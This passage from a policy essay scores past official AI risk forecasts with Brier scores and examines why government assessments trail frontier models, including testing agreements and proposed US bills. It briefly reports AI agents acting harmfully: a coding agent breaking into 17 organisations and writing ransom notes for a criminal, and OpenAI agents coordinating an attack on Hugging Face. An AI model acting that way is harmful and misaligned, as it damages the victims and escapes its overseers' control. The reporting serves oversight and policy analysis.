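If each of the ten lenient errors had been equally likely to fall in either direction, the chance of all ten falling in the same direction would be 1 in 512. But several of them rest on the same evidence. Three claims about hacking failed because of one test, Mythos Preview's takeover of a simulated network. Another three depend on METR's time horizons. Counting each body of evidence once leaves six errors, and the chance of all six falling in the same direction would be 1 in 32.

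The direction of the errors was also partly fixed in advance. Because models improve, a statement that AI can't yet do something can only go out of date by understating what AI can do. Of the ten errors, only the doubling time and the mathematics forecast could easily have been wrong in the other direction. Any exaggeration of the danger would show mainly in the reports' claims about harm, and most of those used words like "could" or gave no way to measure the outcome. The table therefore can't show whether the reports were too alarming.

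### The average score

Ten of the claims have both a probability word and an outcome under at least one rule. For scoring, each word takes the midpoint of its British range in British documents and of its American range in the others.

| Claim | Probability | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex B: progress slows | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Annex B: larger models appear | 97.5% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
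| Annex B: open models lead | 15% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Annex B: hacking fully automated | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Annex A: new competitors | 65% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| NCSC, 2024: advanced uses before 2025 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gladstone: hedge funds developing AI | 67.5% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Homeland Security: AI helps influence campaigns | 67.5% | – | 0.11 |
| Gladstone: at least one of three abilities | 87.5% | – | 0.02 |
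| NCSC, 2025: automated advanced attacks | 30% | – | 0.49 |
| Mean | | 0.074 | 0.113 |

The NCSC's 2025 forecast accounts for more than two-fifths of the lenient total. Without it, the lenient mean falls to 0.071. Including it is slightly unfair to the NCSC, because a forecast that something won't happen can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right until its deadline. The same assessment's forecast about finding and exploiting flaws looks likely to prove correct, and adding it now would lower the lenient mean to 0.105.

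The Annex B forecast on hacking could move the average even more. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who attacked 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. The criminal gave an AI coding agent some preferences and a cover story, then watched it break into networks, steal data and write ransom notes. Someone who accepts that description could say a model had carried out complete attacks by itself, which is the narrow meaning of "fully automate". The forecast would then have failed on two of its three possible deadlines. Its score would rise to 0.49, the strict mean to 0.132 and the lenient mean to 0.153.

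The verdict of "held" still seems right, because a year later the international experts knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world. But reading one case differently would nearly double the strict average.

### Two simple rivals

On either rule, the officials did much better than a forecaster who always answers 50% (a score of 0.25). Beating that score doesn't require knowing anything about AI, because anyone who gives a 30% chance to each of a series of dramatic events will score 0.09 if none of them happens.

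A forecast that assumes recent trends will continue is harder to beat. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to whatever the trend suggests. It would have predicted larger models, more competitors and open models that stayed behind, but no automated attacks. In March 2024, models could do tasks that take a person four minutes. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach about half an hour by the end of 2025 and under two hours by the end of 2026. The attack that Mythos Preview completed would take a person 20 hours.

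| Forecaster | Strict mean | Lenient mean |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and Gladstone | 0.074 | 0.113 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trends continue | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trends continue, but open models overtake closed ones | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The trend follower beats the officials under both rules, but only narrowly under the lenient one, where it makes the same mistake about hacking as the NCSC. The last row shows how much this result depends on hindsight. Open models were improving quickly in 2023, so a trend follower at the time could have expected them to take the lead. With that one prediction changed, the trend follower does worse than the officials.

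Simple rules have also done well in a larger comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains this partly by noting that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly.

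### How the choice of claims changes the result

A scorer can improve the officials' average by adding easy claims. In Annex B, the UK Government used "almost certainly" ten times, and some of these forecasts could hardly fail, such as the forecast that there would be unanticipated risks. The calculation leaves out six distinct "almost certain" claims. If all six came true, adding them would cut the strict mean from 0.074 to 0.040. Choosing the claims that people remember best would probably worsen the average, because people remember dramatic mistakes more than dull successes.

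Vague claims can have a larger effect. The verdict tables for biology, hacking, autonomy, the US assessments and Gladstone have 47 rows, and 17 got no verdict under either rule. Counting those 17 as successes would raise the share of claims that held under the lenient rule from 64% to 78%. Treating each as a 50% forecast would raise the mean under the strict rule to about 0.20. Treating vague forecasts the same way in Mandel and Barnes's study raised the mean only from 0.074 to 0.097, because only a small minority of its forecasts were vague.

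Hindsight is harder to remove. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) used raters who had not seen the forecasts to decide what had happened. The raters did not know whether the forecasters had expected an event to happen. The AI verdicts lack this protection. The rule that a simplified simulation counts, which decides the lenient verdict on the NCSC's 2025 forecast, was made after Mythos Preview's success.

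### How accurate intelligence forecasts usually are

Mandel and Barnes had much better material than anyone scoring the AI papers. The 15 Canadian analysts they studied put a number from 0 to 10 beside most of their unconditional forecasts in internal drafts, then left the numbers out of the finished reports. This let the researchers score what the analysts meant for 1,514 forecasts.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their mean Brier score was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

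The strict mean for the AI claims is also 0.074, but the match is a coincidence. The AI mean comes from seven claims, and the AI forecasts looked further ahead than the Canadian ones, which covered about a year at most.

The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes, who found underconfidence again in a larger follow-up study, suggest that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and readers.

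The AI forecasts show a slight hint of the same underconfidence. Under the strict rule, the seven probabilities implied one or two misses, and there were none. If those probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all seven would still go the expected way about 12% of the time. Under the lenient rule, the ten probabilities implied two or three misses, and there was one. Seven or ten forecasts are too few to distinguish underconfidence from luck.

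Mandel and Barnes also tested a correction that made the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 25% to 10% and 75% to 90%. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and what happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warned other agencies not to copy this without first studying their own records, and the AI forecasts show why. Changing each British "unlikely" from 30% to 10% would improve the total score by 0.24 across the three successes, but on the lenient rule it would worsen the score by 0.32 on the NCSC's one failure.

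Other research is less favourable to officials. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed over 63,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 58% of the time. Their mean Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the mean score from 0.291 to 0.274.

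These officials answered survey questions quickly and alone, while managers and colleagues reviewed the Canadian forecasts before publication. The AI papers are closer to the Canadian reports in this respect. Friedman also summarises two smaller studies of American intelligence. One found that judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time, and the other found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

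Lehner and colleagues' task was more like scoring the AI papers, because their readers had to infer the probabilities. For a 2007 US estimate of Iraq's stability, readers inferred an average probability of 62% for events that happened and 58% for events that didn't, so the estimate barely separated the two. An estimate on terrorism did better, with 79% and 54%. These results may partly reflect the readers' own opinions. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* warns that in a similar study, the probabilities readers inferred were strongly correlated with their personal forecasts.

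### Forecasters outside government

Like governments, some experts and forecasters expected too little of AI. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study released in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

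Most of the panel thought AI would not match virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The error of at least five years was larger than any in the official reports, but we can measure it only because the panel gave a date. The international experts' report of January 2025 did not forecast when AI would match virologists, so o3's result could not contradict it.

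The panel's figures imply that its estimate of the risk should then have risen to about 1.5%. A later survey suggests forecasters did not make this adjustment. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question after o3's result, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3%. The groups and the exact definitions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But people may say a test result would alarm them and then, once it arrives, decide the test meant less than they had thought.

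Parry and colleagues mainly asked forecasters about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. There the forecasters made the opposite mistake, overestimating how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks. In the trial, 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16%, while virologists predicted 40%. After learning the result, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the epidemic risk to 0.2%.

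Superforecasters were worse than experts at predicting AI's test results. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so their Brier scores on the question were 0.95 and 0.84 respectively. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters also underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers had improved by its second year, but the superforecasters were still too cautious.

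## Why government assessments trail the models they describe

Official procedure explains much of the delay in government assessments. By 5 December 2026, the newest evidence in the latest International AI Safety Report was just over a year old, mainly because nobody had published another edition. But procedure can't be the only reason for the errors, because forecasters outside government, who didn't have to wait for advisory panels or summit dates, also underestimated AI.

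### How old the evidence gets

"Strongest" in this table means the longest time horizon in METR's tests, where METR has measured the models. Restricted releases count.

| Edition | Newest evidence | Published | Strongest model discussed | Strongest released in the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | – | May 2024 | GPT-4, Claude 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| First full report | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | o1 (o3 in a late note) | o3 |
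| First Key Update | About the end of August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
| Second Key Update | – | 25 November 2025 | Mainly about safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Second full report | 30 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview |

The August date is an estimate from the latest figures in the update. A stronger model followed every edition within three months, but companies release models so often that this would happen to almost any report. The time between the evidence cut-off and publication is a fairer measure of delay. It was 55 days for the first full report and 65 days for the second, in which Bengio and colleagues used evidence "published before December 2025".

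OpenAI announced o3 15 days into the first of these gaps. In the late note, Bengio asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its risk assessments. He also acknowledged that there was "no information to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks". The second report has no such note, although GPT-5.2 came out between its cut-off and its publication.

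Readers use a report until the next one appears, and its evidence ages in the meantime. The newest evidence in the first full report was 314 days old when the First Key Update arrived. Without the update, readers would have relied on that evidence until the second full report, when it would have been 425 days old. Averaged over the period between the two full reports, the update cut the age of the newest evidence from 240 days to about 159.

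Nothing similar happened in 2026. The second report's evidence was 65 days old at publication and 370 days old on 5 December. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizon METR measured rose from 4.9 hours to about a working week.

### Where the time goes

A model's abilities pass through four stages before they reach a reader of the international reports.

| Stage | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
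| Only the company has the model | Mythos Preview | 42 days |
| Researchers test it and publish | UK AI Security Institute's hacking test | Up to 23 days |
| | Laboratory trial with novices | About nine months |
| Writers finish and the report comes out | The two full reports | 55 and 65 days |
| Readers wait for the next report on capabilities | Since January 2025 | 259 days, 111 days, and 305 days so far |

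Trials with people and the wait between reports take the longest. Earlier access to models would shorten only the first two stages and do little to speed up a trial that requires people to spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

### What companies know first

In October 2023 the UK Government wrote in Annex A that developers might know more than anyone else about when their next models would arrive and what those models could do, and that outsiders without access would still find this hard to monitor. Annex B made a similar point. Annex A listed five other obstacles: the pace of development, secrecy about training data, disagreement over how to measure progress, the difficulty of interpreting models and a shortage of good tests.

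Officials could ask the companies, but they had reason to be wary of the answers. The experts consulted for Annex A gave dates for artificial general intelligence ranging from 2025 to 2070, or said it would never arrive. Several people at the leading companies thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. The annex warned that companies' need to attract investment was "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry said, even in private. This caution was sensible, but it meant discounting the views of the people who had seen the most of the technology.

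Checking a company's claims independently is also expensive. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, a cost that had risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the work. The companies also had internal models more capable than any the public could use.

In the one well-documented case, the head start was fairly short: Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its restricted release. Other companies may keep models to themselves for longer, since they don't have to reveal when they began using a model internally.

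Outsiders may have a bigger problem finding out what went wrong inside a company. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that further details of the OpenAI agents' July attack on Hugging Face came out only afterwards, including that the agents had communicated and worked together. In September, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". That was an exaggeration, because government testers had already examined dozens of models. The letter also complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that complaint is harder to dismiss.

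### Studies and secrets

The international reports summarise published research, so they usually cover a model's abilities only after someone has tested the model and published the results. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, came out just after the second full report, and by December 2026 no edition had covered it.

A recent report can describe rather old models. The February 2026 edition cites a study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced programmers. A reader who took the result as a description of AI in 2026 would have been about a year behind.

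The research behind government assessments takes so long that citing only preprints, which researchers release before formal review, would save little time. Many of the references in Annex A were already preprints, as the UK Government admitted, so waiting for journal review is not the main cause of the delay.

A further problem is that much weapons research is classified, as Bengio noted in January 2025. Annex B could draw on intelligence assessments, but a report whose advisory panel included nominees from both China and the United States could hardly do the same. Even researchers with clearance face limits, because testing for some abilities may mean having a model do part of the work of making a weapon.

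### Thirty countries and a summit date

Review by about 30 countries seems an obvious cause of delay. Outside specialists first comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Review by an international advisory panel appears to add weeks to the delay rather than many months. The First Key Update had a panel drawn from 30 countries and still came out about six weeks after the period covered by its latest figures. Panel members can't veto a sentence, because the writers decide which comments to accept.

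Review may also make the wording more cautious. A sentence that has to satisfy officials from many countries and the companies it describes will probably be milder than one written by a single researcher, though this is hard to test without seeing the drafts. The reports do acknowledge some disagreements. In January 2025, for example, Bengio reported that experts expected anything from slow to extremely rapid progress.

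The publication schedule has a clearer effect. Planning for the second full report ran from February to July 2025, which left only four or five months before the evidence cut-off. Each of the three main editions came out ahead of a summit, first in Seoul, then in Paris and then in India. A summit gives a report an audience of ministers, but the writers can't wait two weeks for an important result or publish early when a new model changes the evidence.

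### "No evidence" without a test

The interim report's finding of "no strong evidence" on biological weapons gave no information about practical laboratory work, because nobody had tested whether AI helped with it.

How much a negative result should reassure a reader depends on how likely the study was to notice a real effect. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI doubles a novice's odds of success and that it makes no difference. If *d* is the chance that the study would detect the doubling, and the study has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the reader's estimate after a negative result should be:

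(1 − *d*) / ((1 − *d*) + 0.95)

| Study | Chance of detecting the effect | Estimate after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| No study at all | – | 50% |
| The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | 36% | 40% |
| A much larger trial | 90% | 10% |

In May 2024, little laboratory research existed. The interim report explained this, but a minister's briefing is more likely to repeat "no strong evidence" than that explanation.

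This habit also adds to the delay, because the reassuring phrase stands until somebody designs a test that could contradict it. The Virology Capabilities Test came out 11 months after the interim report. "Nobody has tested this" would have been just as accurate in 2024, and it would have shown governments which research to fund.

By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had warned that a model's risk is not necessarily low just because testers searched for dangerous behaviour and found none, particularly if they had little time or limited access to the model.

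### The evidence dilemma

Since January 2025, the international reports have used the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice this lag leaves governments. If they act early, they may impose rules that prove useless or harmful and are hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, it may come too late to prevent the harm.

Suppose *p* is the chance that a danger is real, *e* the chance that a safeguard would work, *L* the loss it would prevent and *C* its cost. Acting now is worthwhile if:

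*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

If a safeguard has an even chance of preventing a loss 50 times its cost, a government should act once it thinks the danger is more than 4% likely. A scientist would need a much higher probability to call the evidence strong. If a report describes the evidence only as "limited" or "growing", the minister can't tell whether the danger is 1% or 20% likely, and the decision depends on that.

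The formula leaves out the value of waiting. Delay makes sense if a good study is about to appear and little can go wrong in the meantime, but less so when the danger comes from an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall it.

Bengio described two ways to make the dilemma less severe. In the first, governments or companies decide in advance which new evidence will trigger which safeguard, so they don't have to restart the argument each time. In the second, developers have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. If nobody has run an adequate test, the company has to wait, whereas under the usual approach the public bears the risk until a test exists.

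Faster reports would solve only part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. An up-to-date report could help an official decide next week whether to ask a company to restrict a model, but a law based on it would still come several model generations later.

### The case for a slower report

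Early results are often wrong. Epoch AI had to correct its FrontierMath exam, METR had to correct some of its time horizons, and DARPA had to correct the results of its hacking contest. A report that used the first versions would have misinformed its readers.

Biology is the best argument for patience. In a trial, far fewer novices completed the core laboratory tasks with AI's help than forecasters had predicted. If a government had announced in 2025 that AI enabled novices to do this work, the trial would have contradicted it within a year. People might then have been less willing to listen in April 2026, when officials had good reason to warn them about hacking.

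Research is also hard to summarise before researchers have reached some conclusions. Bengio wrote that work on general-purpose AI was in many cases "not yet settled science". Experts who summarise such a field every few weeks could report each new paper as a change of direction.

But extra time doesn't guarantee accuracy. The First Key Update's mistake about the DARPA contest remained in the full report nearly four months later, even though many more people had reviewed that report.

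Waiting is also harder to justify for some claims than for others. Measuring how much AI helps a novice requires a trial with people, which takes months. Testing whether a model can take over a simulated network takes a few weeks, and one success is enough to disprove the claim that models "cannot yet" do it. The report could have covered Mythos Preview in a short note, like the one on o3, without revising the rest of the text.

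### Key Updates

Speed was one reason Bengio and colleagues wrote the Key Updates. Another was that people quickly get used to new abilities. Reasoning models were a novelty in January 2025 and ordinary tools by October, which made it hard to judge how fast AI was improving.

The first update cut the average age of the evidence by about a third between the two full reports. The second was about safeguards, so it added much less to what readers knew about capabilities. No further update followed the February 2026 report, and from then until 5 December the newest evidence was on average about 218 days old, compared with 159 in 2025, so most of the improvement had been lost.

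### Early testing in the UK

The UK AI Security Institute has been much faster. It published its results for Mythos Preview at most 23 days after the restricted release, so readers could learn about the model's hacking ability long before any new international report could have covered it.

The institute's tests cover one model and a few abilities at a time, so they can't replace a report that weighs evidence from many sources. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results across models and subjects, but it also becomes outdated between editions.

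These faster results could still have reached readers of the slower report. The institute provided nine of the 14 members of the second full report's secretariat, so people who worked on the report had colleagues who knew that the "cannot yet" judgement was in doubt. But there was no regular way to attach new results to a published judgement.

### American testing agreements

The US government's testing centre first announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's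 Hardware reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that an executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. If companies comply, officials could know about a model's abilities up to a month before the public does.

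Outsiders can't tell how well this works. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for the tests but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) covered it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

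The agreements have probably reduced the delay inside the government. They have had no measurable effect on published assessments, which are all that hospitals, local governments and foreign officials can use. There may be good reasons to keep a particular result secret, such as when it reveals a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. It is harder to see why the list of abilities tested, or the date of each test, would need the same protection.

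### Evaluators inside companies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
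| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government must approve a model before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to give officials access to what companies know privately, because evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. For Mythos Preview, this could have given officials an extra six weeks, when only Anthropic had the model. The evaluators might also see failed tests and incidents that a company would leave out of its report. They would need enough independence to disagree with the people they worked beside every day, and the public would learn about a model sooner only if the government published their findings.

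None of the three proposals is law, so none has shortened the delay yet. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is too early to know what the auditors will be able to see or publish.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimated in November 2026, it would double five times in that time. Evaluators would then start work on models that could handle tasks 32 times as long as those known when the bill was written.
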